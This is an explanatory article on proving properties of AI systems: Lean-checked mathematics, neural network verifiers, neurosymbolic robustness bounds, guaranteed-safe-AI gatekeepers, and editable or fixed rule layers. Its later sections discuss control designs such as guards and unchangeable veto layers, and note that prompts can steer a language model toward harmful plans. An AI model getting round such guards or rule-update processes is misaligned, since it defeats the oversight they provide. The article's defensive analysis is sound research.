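He considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of one of the groups were wrong, the classification would probably be false, and then no proof of it would compile. This reasoning does not work for every theorem, since an error can also make a statement easier to prove.

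A correct proof can also establish a different theorem from the one its paper claims. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that the code did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but its Lean code checks only a corollary.

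A similar dispute concerns the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, for which OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, an interview with de Moura, reports that mathematicians disagree about whether the theorem answers the original question. The proof had passed checkers that community members built themselves, so the disagreement is about the theorem's statement, not the proof's logic.

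## How much can be proved about a system that contains a neural network?

A trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function, so people can prove theorems about it. They can prove, for example, that tiny changes to a particular photograph will not change the network's answer, and can extend such a proof to rules that use the answer. They cannot prove that a network recognises every pedestrian, because nobody has a mathematical definition of what pedestrians look like in an image.

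### What verification covers

Testing checks a network on a finite number of inputs. Verification proves a statement about every input in a region, usually infinitely many:

for every input in the region, the output stays within a stated range

The region often consists of one photograph and every variation of it in which each pixel changes by at most a small amount, ε. A network is robust for that photograph if it classifies all of these images correctly. The proof does not cover a second photograph taken a moment later.

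When a network has only a few inputs, the region can include every situation the network might encounter. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes control problems with two to six inputs in which a safety requirement must hold for every state within fixed limits.

### Passing intervals through the layers

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network with a range. For example, a network might have two inputs, a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. One neuron in the middle layer computes a + b and another computes a − b. Both then apply ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with 0. The output is the first neuron's value minus the second's.

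1. The first neuron lies between 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9.
2. The second lies between 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Neither range includes negative numbers, so ReLU changes nothing.
3. The output lies between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

These bounds are sound, since no permitted input gives an output outside them, but they are too wide. The output equals (a + b) − (a − b) = 2b, which lies between 0.2 and 0.6. The method bounds each neuron separately, even though both depend on the same a and b, so it combines extremes that cannot occur together.

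Suppose the designers need the output to stay above 0.05. It does, but a range from 0 to 0.8 is too wide to prove it. The verifier can then split the region in two. The same three steps give a range from 0.1 to 0.7 both for a between 0.4 and 0.5 and for a between 0.5 and 0.6, so the requirement holds in both halves. This technique is a form of branch and bound, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

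Another approach translates the network into constraints and uses a solver to search for an input that breaks the requirement. If the solver shows that no such input exists, the requirement holds. The answer is exact, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in all cases.

### What the best verifiers achieve

The best tools compute tighter bounds than simple intervals, split the region where necessary and run on GPUs. α,β-CROWN, which won the main track of the 2026 competition, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving the requirement in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The competition's networks ranged from about a hundred parameters to 138 million. Participants vote on which problems to include, so the high success rate does not carry over to networks in general.

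One set of problems came from image classifiers trained to be easier to verify. The table shows how often they were right on unchanged pictures, and how often α,β-CROWN could prove that they stayed right under every permitted change. CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs, and 2/255 means two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

| Pictures and largest change per pixel | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Undecided after 1,000 seconds |
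|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Networks that were robust to larger changes were much less accurate. The wider network classified slightly more pictures correctly than the ordinary one, but the verifier could prove less about it and ran out of time more than twice as often.

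Verifiers also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. They recorded none from the second-placed tool, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. The correct answer to most problems is unknown, so some errors may have gone unnoticed. A long-term goal of the competition is for tools to output proofs that others can check, as Lean does for mathematics.

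Even a correct proof may describe a slightly different network from the one in use. Many verifiers assume exact real numbers, but computers round, which can change the result in borderline cases. *TorchLean* (2026) points out that if the wrong network is exported, a certificate for it is still a certificate, "but not for the intended computation". TorchLean addresses this by defining the network once in Lean and using that definition both to run and to verify it.

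Some designers choose networks that are easier to analyse. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses networks made of logic gates, such as "and" and "or", instead of multiplications. A SAT solver can then check requirements such as fairness across all inputs. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) contrasts verification after training with components that are correct by design, such as output layers that give forbidden combinations zero probability.

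### Carrying the bounds through the rules

The rules in a probabilistic neurosymbolic system are also arithmetic, so bounds can pass through them as well. Suppose a verifier has proved that, for every permitted variation of a camera image, the network's probability of a red light lies between 0.85 and 0.95 and that of a pedestrian between 0.1 and 0.2. If the system treats the two as independent, the probability that at least one is present is

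- at least 1 − (1 − 0.85) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.865
- at most 1 − (1 − 0.95) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.96

A car that brakes whenever this probability exceeds 0.5 will brake for every image in the region. Without the independence assumption, the bounds would be 0.85 and 1, which lead to the same decision. But the bounds only limit the network's outputs and don't show that those outputs are correct. If the network mistakes a green light for a red one, a verifier can prove that it makes the same mistake on every variation of the image.

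In this example, the lowest inputs give the lowest result. That isn't true of every rule. The probability that exactly one of the two is present is

red × (1 − pedestrian) + pedestrian × (1 − red)

Such a formula always reaches its minimum and maximum when each input is at one end of its range. Trying the four combinations gives exact bounds of 0.71 and 0.86, but with 30 symbols an exact search might have to try about a billion combinations. Ordinary interval arithmetic avoids this search, but it gives wider bounds of 0.685 and 0.885 because it treats the two halves of the formula separately.

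Manginas, Manginas and colleagues prove in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) that a yes-or-no version of the exact problem is NP^PP-complete. Roughly, it is as hard as any problem that combines a search over exponentially many candidates with a weighted count for each. They therefore accept wider bounds. Their method compiles the rules into an arithmetic circuit, as DeepProbLog does, and attaches the circuit to the network as if it were more layers. An existing verifier, auto_LiRPA, then passes intervals through the whole system.

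### Verifying digit sums and a driving rule

In the first experiment, a small network with 98% accuracy read between two and six handwritten digits, and a circuit computed the probability of each possible sum. Manginas and colleagues compared their method with one that used the same intervals for the network but searched for exact bounds in the rules. The table shows the share of sums that each method proved robust when every pixel could change by up to 0.001.

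| Number of digits | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals throughout | 90.6% | 86.1% | 81.2% | 76.7% |
| Exact bounds for the rules | 90.6% | 86.2% | 81.3% | 78.3% |

The approximation cost little. Part of the decline comes from ordinary reading errors, which alone would make about 10% of five-digit sums wrong.

The difference in speed was much larger. When pixels could change by up to 0.01, the exact method did not finish a single sum of five or six digits in 72 hours, even with up to 1,024 processor threads available. The interval method used one thread and completed every experiment within the limit. Marabou, a solver-based exact verifier, took an average of 314 seconds per image to check the digit network alone.

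The second experiment used 3,143 frames from dashcam videos, each with 240 × 320 pixels in three colours. One six-layer network detected red lights and cars in front, and another decided whether to brake or accelerate. The rules required the car to brake for a red light or a car in front, and always to brake or accelerate, but never both. A frame counted as robust if the probability that the outputs satisfied these rules stayed above 0.5 for every permitted change. Each frame took about 0.09 seconds to check.

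| Largest change per pixel | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test frames proved robust | 96.8% | 92.7% | 82.6% | 6.2% | 0% |

These changes are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, one step of brightness in an ordinary digital image is 1/255, or about 0.004. The largest change in the table is then a quarter of a step, and the method could prove nothing at that size. The bounds may be too wide, so this doesn't show that the networks would break the rule. Manginas and colleagues expect tighter bounds, and training designed for verification, to make proofs possible for larger changes.

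The experiment also checked only whether the two networks' outputs were consistent. A frame would pass if the detector missed a red light and the other network accelerated, because the rule requires braking only when the detector reports something. Newer certified bounds, such as those of Valentin and colleagues for digit sums and Sudoku, apply to one exact input instead of a region around it.

### Using a second network to define a stop sign

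Robustness is a modest requirement. The designers of a car would rather prove that it slows down whenever there is a stop sign ahead, but they would first have to define "stop sign" in terms of pixels, for every position, angle and kind of light. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Xie, Kersting and Neider, 2022) points out that anyone who could write such a definition could use it to detect stop signs without machine learning.

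Their solution is to let a second network supply the definition. If f is the network that controls the car and g is a network trained to detect stop signs, the requirement becomes

for every image x: if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

Both networks are now part of one mathematical statement. The verifier writes a constraint for every neuron in f and g and uses a solver to search for an image on which g outputs yes and f outputs something other than decelerate.

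Xie and colleagues built a prototype on top of Marabou and tested it on a simpler requirement, that if g recognises a certain class of picture, f must assign the picture to that class. With German traffic signs, the prototype proved this for all ten classes they tried, in five repetitions with different networks. With handwritten digits, it found counterexamples in every case except one, which ran out of time. They had not trained the networks to satisfy the requirement, and they suspect that it held for the traffic signs because the images were so coarse.

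The networks were tiny. For the traffic signs, f had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, g had three of 5, and the images had only 256 input values. The study was a proof of concept and was not meant to show how far the idea scales. At the time, the researchers had to modify Marabou to handle several networks at once. The 2026 competition introduced a standard format, VNN-LIB 2.0, that lets users write requirements involving several networks directly.

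A second network can also make counterexamples more useful. When a requirement covers all possible images, the solver often finds a counterexample that looks like random noise. Xie and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct ordinary digits and restricted the requirement to images that this network could reconstruct well. The counterexamples then looked much more like digits.

A proof of this kind is relative to g's classifications. If g misses 2% of stop signs, the car can ignore those signs and still satisfy the requirement. If g never classified anything as a stop sign, every controller would satisfy it. If g mistakes other objects for stop signs, the requirement obliges the car to brake for them. The verifier cannot detect any of these errors, because the proof defines a stop sign as whatever g classifies as one.

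Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably giving it a different design, so that the two are less likely to share mistakes. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks. That would give everyone the same definition, but someone would still have to test the reference network on real stop signs, and such a test is never exhaustive.

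### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes to extend proofs from individual networks to the effects of AI systems on the world. An AI system is guaranteed safe, in their sense, if it comes with a quantitative guarantee based on three components:

- a *world model*, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
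- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which establishes that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or a sound upper limit on the probability that it does. The argument for this approach is that a proof covers every situation the model allows, while tests cover only the situations somebody tried. This matters when a failure in a single untested situation could cause a catastrophe.

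A shield for a car is a small example. Its world model includes the car's speed and braking distance, its specification forbids collisions, and its verifier is the algorithm that computes which states are safe. Guaranteed safe AI would apply the same scheme to far more capable systems and complicated surroundings.

### Incomplete models, missing harms and scale

Critics first target the world model, because no model of the physical world is complete. A model of a car on dry asphalt leaves out ice, so a proof based on it does not apply to an icy road. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the model need not be complete, and that how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system will operate. It adds that the model should, where possible, allow for more effects than will really occur.

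This is a good answer for a warehouse robot whose surroundings engineers control, and a weaker one for a system that acts in the open world. The overall risk obeys a simple inequality:

probability of harm ≤ probability of harm if the model is right + probability that the model is wrong

If a proof limits the first term to one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the total is only known to be below about 1%. A better proof cannot reduce the second term. The definition allows a range of world models instead of just one, which helps with known uncertainties such as the state of the road, but not with effects that none of the models include.

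Specifications have a similar gap. A car that never collides with anything can still block an ambulance. Marra and colleagues warn in their workshop paper that a system may provably satisfy its specification and still fail to do what the user intended. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for several specifications at once, so designers can add a rule about ambulances, but only if they think of it. Specifying many harms also requires terms like "pedestrian" or "injury", which are as hard to define as a stop sign. A specification network could supply these terms, but the guarantee would then depend on that network.

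Scale is a more technical objection. The largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters, while large language models have many billions, and the competition's problems mostly concern small regions around particular inputs. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) describes end-to-end verification of robots and similar systems as computationally intractable and proposes verifying the parts separately, using each part's guarantee as an assumption for the next. For example, the guarantee for the shield that subtracts 10 m from every distance reading depends on the sensor never being off by more than 10 m. Somebody then has to establish that limit for the perception network, which again requires a definition of an obstacle.

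When full certification is infeasible, Marra and colleagues suggest proving bounds on probabilities, certifying individual components, or giving guarantees that hold only under stated operating conditions. They say researchers have yet to establish when guarantees for the parts extend to the whole system.

Another way around the problem of scale is to check what a large model produces instead of the model itself, as Lean does with proofs. A large model could design a small controller and write a proof that the controller is safe, and a simple program could check the proof. The objections about world models and specifications would remain.

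### The British research programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build such a system with its Safeguarded AI programme, whose first thesis appeared in 2024. The programme planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and mathematical proofs to understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It aimed to give AI the kind of quantitative safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

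The programme had three parts. The first would create a language and software for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs. The second would use advanced AI to help experts build the models and to train systems that can be verified. The help with building models was also a response to the objection that they take too much work. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation for this second part. The third would test the gatekeeper in applications such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

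By 2026, ARIA had moved its efforts away from the second part as originally conceived, expanded the first, and shifted the applications mainly towards cybersecurity. It attributes the change to the rapid advance of frontier AI. Dalrymple, who launched the programme, became a technical adviser, and *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis, lists Ammann as programme director. ARIA says the programme's core mission of developing a mathematical toolkit for assuring AI is unchanged.

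Cybersecurity avoids some of the difficulties of the original plan. A program's code already describes precisely what the program should do when it runs, so a verifier needs to model less of the physical world than it would for a power grid or a clinical trial. People still have to specify what counts as secure, and the proof covers attacks through the hardware only if the model includes the hardware.

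## Should the rules be fixed by people or learned from data?

A proof about a system covers only the rules the system had when somebody checked it. The early systems that wrote rules into a neural network's weights were designed to let training change those rules.

### Rules as starting weights

*Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1994) presented one such system, KBANN, which turns a set of roughly correct rules into a network and then trains the network on examples.

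Each conclusion becomes a neuron, and each condition becomes a connection with a weight of 4. The neuron subtracts a threshold from its total input before it applies the sigmoid curve. If one condition is enough for the conclusion, the threshold is 2. The stop rule becomes

stop = σ(4 × red light + 4 × pedestrian − 2)

A red light alone gives σ(2) ≈ 0.88, and an empty road gives σ(−2) ≈ 0.12, so the untrained network makes the same decisions as the rule.

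KBANN also adds connections, with weights near zero, to inputs the rule doesn't mention, such as whether it is night. Suppose the examples come from drivers who drive through red lights at night. Training could then move the weight for "night" from 0 to −3. A red light at night now gives σ(4 − 3 − 2) ≈ 0.27, and the car drives on. The same weight lowers the output for a pedestrian at night to 0.27, unless training on other examples raises it again.

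KBANN was designed to make such revisions, because its rules were guesses about nature. Towell and Shavlik tested it on promoters, short stretches of DNA that precede genes. Their rules came from the biological literature and recognised none of the 53 promoters in the data. After training on 80 examples, the network had an error rate of 7.5%. It came within five percentage points of that rate after about 15 examples, while an ordinary network needed more than 50 to approach its own final error rate. Although the rules could not classify promoters by themselves, they still directed the network to relevant parts of the DNA.

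In KBANN, designers can exempt a rule from revision by marking it as definitional, which freezes its weights. A frozen neuron keeps computing the same conclusion, but later neurons can learn to ignore it. Training can change the other rules even when they are correct. Because training cannot add a rule, it may distort a correct one to make up for one that is missing.

Garcez and Zaverucha (1999) developed a related design called CILP in *The connectionist inductive learning and logic programming system*. According to *Fast Relational Learning using Bottom Clause Propositionalization with Artificial Neural Networks* (França, Zaverucha and d'Avila Garcez, 2013), each rule gets its own neuron in a middle layer, and the network feeds its conclusions back in as new inputs. If one rule derives "hazard" from a red light and another derives "stop" from a hazard, the first pass activates "hazard"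 and the second activates "stop". After training, CILP extracts a revised logic program from the weights.

Extracting the rules from a trained network lets people read the revisions that training made. Towell and Shavlik report in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* that the rules they extracted came close to the networks' own accuracy. But two classifiers with the same accuracy can still disagree on individual cases, so approving the extracted rules does not amount to approving the network.

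For a system like CILP, mathematicians can prove that the initial network computes exactly what the rules imply. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) points out that this proof applies only before training. As training continues, the knowledge encoded in the network may "simply disappear", and no theorem guarantees that even the useful parts will survive.

### Learning rules by gradient descent

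Other systems start without rules and search for them. Inductive logic programming, the traditional method, looks for a logic program that derives all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A single wrong label can prevent it from finding the intended rule. Evans and Grefenstette (2017), in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data*, made the search differentiable so that it could tolerate such errors.

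Their system generates many candidate rules from templates and gives each one a trainable weight, whereas a traditional search would switch each one on or off. It applies the rules to the known facts, adds the weighted conclusions to those facts, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. It then compares the result with the examples and adjusts the weights by gradient descent.

A simplified version of one of their tasks, learning which numbers are even, shows how this works. Let 0 be even, and let there be two candidates with a weight of 0.5 each:

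- if y is even and x = y + 1, then x is even
- if y is even and x = y + 2, then x is even

After one round, the numbers 1 and 2 are both even to degree 0.5. The examples label 2 as even and 1 as not even, so correcting both errors shifts weight from the first candidate to the second. Once the second has nearly all the weight, further rounds derive that 4, 6, 8 and so on are even. The actual task is harder, because the system is given only which number follows which and must construct the relation "two more than" from that.

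Evans and Grefenstette report that their method performed reasonably well with up to 20% of the training labels wrong. It also worked when a neural network supplied the facts by reading handwritten digits. Its main limit is memory, which restricted it to predicates with at most two arguments and to fairly small problems.

A learner that tolerates wrong labels may also ignore rare exceptions, which is a problem when the rules are meant to govern behaviour. If one example in a hundred shows an ambulance rightly crossing a red light, the learner may treat it as a labelling error. It cannot distinguish a mistake from a rare exception unless the facts include whatever separates the two.

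By 2025 and 2026, rules were coming from more varied sources. In the Tufts robot study, a solver inferred them from demonstrations, and in MENTOR a language model translates them from a written manual. Both methods store explicit rules outside any network's weights, so a person can read, correct and freeze them before use. A rule learned from data can still become authoritative, but somebody has to check it before taking responsibility for it.

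### Expert rules and narrow questions

Accountability is the main advantage of rules that people write and keep separate from the network. An auditor can find the rule behind a decision and ask its author to defend it. If the rule is wrong, the people responsible can change it and record why. Further training of the network doesn't change the rules.

Law is a natural setting for this, since legal rules already have authors and procedures for changing them. von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, tested a system for deciding whether social media posts break the German law against incitement to hatred. In Rulemapping, a legal expert draws the law as a tree of conditions. For one part of the offence, the tree amounts to:

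(incitement to hatred or call for violent or arbitrary measures) and suited to disturbing the public peace and protected target

A language model answers a narrow yes-or-no question for each condition, using a short summary of case law and commentary, and a program combines the answers. One post in the data calls ethnic Germans subhuman and demands their destruction. It calls for violence, and its target counts as a protected group. But on von Cossel's reading, it fails the condition about public peace because a majority population does not face a realistic threat of exclusion, so the program finds no offence under this provision.

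The test compared Rulemapping with two prompts that asked the model directly for a verdict. One included the same kind of legal material and step-by-step instructions, while the other gave only a short description of the task. The table covers 868 posts on which two trained lay annotators agreed. Precision is the share of flagged posts that the annotators had labelled punishable, and recall is the share of punishable posts that the system flagged.

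| Precision / recall | Rulemapping | Prompt with legal material | Short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 0.69 | 0.35 / 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.99 | 0.37 / 0.91 |
| o1 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.48 / 0.91 | 0.37 / 0.93 | 0.28 / 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.75 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.94 | 0.34 / 0.95 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.73 / 0.14 | 0.29 / 1.00 | 0.33 / 0.97 |

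Without the tree, the models flagged far too many posts. For example, most of them flagged posts denying the Holocaust, which a different subsection covers. Adding legal material to the prompt helped little, since nothing forced the final verdict to follow from the model's findings on each condition.

The same tree produced a recall of 0.91 with one model and 0.14 with another. The program enforced fixed rules, but the models applied different standards for what counts as incitement or a threat to public peace. A single wrong "no" on a required condition is enough to classify a punishable post as not punishable. On 102 posts labelled by a legal expert, only nine of them punishable, GPT-4o's precision fell to 0.62, and GPT-5 mini found none of the nine.

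The models are not the strongest of late 2026, and von Cossel is affiliated with the Rulemapping Group. He proposes screening large numbers of posts with a plain prompt, because it misses very few, and then using Rulemapping to examine the flagged posts before an expert sees them.

### Who may edit the norms in GRACE

Legal experts can revise a Rulemapping tree whenever the law changes. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, make revision part of the design. They argue that nobody can write a complete set of moral rules in advance for a system such as a therapy assistant. GRACE divides the work among three modules:

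- The *Moral Module* holds the norms as explicit rules with priorities, and works out which types of action they permit.
- The *Decision-Making Module* contains the AI agent, which chooses an action.
- The *Guard* checks the chosen action and blocks it if it doesn't fit a permitted type.

A Moral Advisor outside the system can correct the norms. The advisor may be a person, a committee or another source of norms. The agent might be able to challenge a norm, but the advisor has the final say.

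Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary assistant that has two rules. It must protect private data, and it must follow a patient's explicit wishes, with the second rule taking priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is private, so the rules only permit the assistant to protect it, and the assistant does nothing. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm. The Moral Module makes this a third rule and ranks it above the privacy rule, the only one that applied in this case.

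Then a patient sends the same message and asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule requires a report, the rule about wishes forbids one, and neither has priority. The Moral Module permits both actions and leaves the choice to the agent, so the Guard would let it stay silent. The advisor can add a priority, but may notice that one is missing only after the agent has made the wrong choice.

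In this design, people can rewrite the norms through a channel that records their reasons, but the agent's training cannot. The guarantee is limited because something has to recognise from a message that harm is foreseeable, and the Guard's check may only be probabilistic in complicated settings. Jahn and colleagues point to two proof-of-concept implementations but have yet to evaluate the full system.

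### A veto that nobody can change

A more radical idea is to put the most important prohibitions into firmware, the low-level software built into a device, and let nobody change them. A language model could propose actions, but a fixed layer would check each one and could veto it. The argument for this is that safety training is stored in a model's weights, where later training can undo it. If a model judges its own proposals, the same error can also lead it to propose a bad action and then approve it. A clever prompt may persuade a language model to propose a harmful plan, but it cannot change how a fixed rule compares two numbers.

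Suppose the layer vetoes any action with more than a 10% chance of killing someone. Firmware can easily compare a probability with 10%, but something has to estimate that probability first. For a car near a crossing, this in practice takes a learned model that recognises the people in view and predicts where they will walk. If the model estimates the risk at 2% when it is 40%, the layer lets the car drive on. An attacker who cannot change the threshold can try to fool the model. Freezing the model would protect it from later training but also preserve its mistakes.

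The idea works better when a device can measure the trigger directly. A stop button can cut power to a robot's motors whatever the robot's network computes, and a speed limiter can count the turns of a wheel. Even then, inaction isn't always safe. If a stop button halts a car on a railway crossing, it puts the passengers in danger.

Making the layer unchangeable protects it from training but also prevents people from correcting it. A company can get the same protection by locking each version of its rules and replacing it with a new version, as long as the governed system has no access to the replacement process and the company records who approved each change. That process also needs protection, because anyone who controls it can change the rules.

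### The cost of writing rules by hand

Towell and Shavlik list the main complaints about rules that people write. For most real tasks, complete and correct rules are nearly impossible to write. A thorough attempt can take thousands of interacting rules, and the effects of changing one become hard to predict.

Towell and Shavlik's own material supports the first complaint. Besides promoters, they used rules from the biological literature to find splice junctions, which are the boundaries of the DNA stretches that a cell removes when it makes proteins. The rules found 40% of one type of boundary and only 3% of the other. Wrong rules can also be worse than none. When Towell and Shavlik reversed about 30% of the conditions in the promoter rules, the resulting networks did worse than ordinary networks.

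Researchers at Imperial College wrote the British Nationality Act as a Prolog program. According to von Cossel, critics objected that such programs cannot handle legal terms that are vague and depend on context. Rulemapping gives those terms to a language model, but people still have to write the tree and the summaries. For the hate speech law, a legal researcher spent about three hours on the first version and another four to five hours refining it on around 50 cases. That time is easier to justify for a law that a platform applies thousands of times a day than for one that rarely comes up.

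Rules learned from data can still miss cases. A network has few examples to learn from when a situation is rare, whereas a person can write a rule for a situation that has never occurred.

### Does learning overtake hand-built knowledge?

The best-known argument against hand-built knowledge comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. In 2019 he argued that general methods that use growing computing power eventually overtake systems built on expert knowledge. d'Avila Garcez and Odense partly agree. They write that results have improved when networks were freer to find patterns without experts' guidance, and conclude that built-in knowledge has to remain open to revision.

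KBANN's results fit the argument. With few examples, its error rate was about 20 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's on both DNA tasks. On promoters, the advantage shrank to about four points with the largest training set. On splice junctions, which had far more examples, the ordinary network ended up two points ahead. Towell and Shavlik suggest that the rules may have kept KBANN from finding a solution very different from the one the experts had in mind.

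d'Avila Garcez and Odense reply that purely data-driven systems still have trouble with reliability, fairness and their demand for data and energy, so expert knowledge may still help. Marcus argues that language models are no substitute for well-specified conventional algorithms, and that a good hybrid picks the right tool for each job. Part of his evidence is a 2025 study by Apple in which language models solved small versions of the Tower of Hanoi but failed on larger ones. That finding says little about the strongest models of late 2026.

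Current systems offer some support to both sides. Levent Alpöge found his proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Claude, a general-purpose learned model, as Sutton would expect. People trust the proof because Lean, whose rules people wrote, checked every step. In the tests of CPUNeSy, language models also did much better on multi-step legal questions when they left the derivation to an exact program. Learned models now do much of the work of finding answers, while hand-built programs remain valuable for calculating and checking them.

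Sutton's argument is about which methods perform best, so it applies most strongly to rules that describe the world. The promoter rules were a hypothesis, and the data showed that they were wrong. A traffic law, by contrast, is a decision about how people should drive, and it would not become false if half of all drivers ignored red lights. A network that revised the law to match their behaviour would predict drivers more accurately but obey the law less often. There is therefore a good case for training a network to recognise red lights, but a poor case for letting training determine whether it stops at them.

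The distinction does not settle every case. Legislators chose the public peace condition in the German law, but applying it requires a judgment about the world. Experts can fix the condition and the guidance on how to read it, but a model still has to judge each post.

### Symbolic structure that training produces

One traditional reason for building symbols into a system is that networks seemed unable to represent structure without them. For example, a network that represents a sentence by adding up one vector for each word gives "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" the same representation. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, present evidence that trained networks solve this problem without built-in symbols.

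Their hypothesis is that a network combines each element with its role, such as subject or object. In the simplest case, let A, B and C be 1, 2 and 3, and let the first and second letters of a pair have separate places. The pair CA is then [3, 1] and AC is [1, 3], whereas a plain sum gives 4 for both. The general formula is

representation = W × (sum of element ⊗ role) + b

The symbol ⊗ stands for multiplying every number in the element's vector by every number in the role's vector. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result, so the structure isn't visible from the numbers alone.

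McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal representations of seven language models. When they replaced the original representations with the formula's output, the models' behaviour remained largely the same. The researchers also edited the structure directly. After they moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the network behaved as if the lawyer were clever. They studied one model, GPT-OSS-20b, in detail on arithmetic, logic, code and language.

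This weakens the case for adding symbols just so that a network can represent structure. It may also give people a way to inspect networks without an explicit symbolic part. But the formula is an approximation, and it describes how a network represents its input, not what the network must do with that input. Training produced the structure, so further training can change it.
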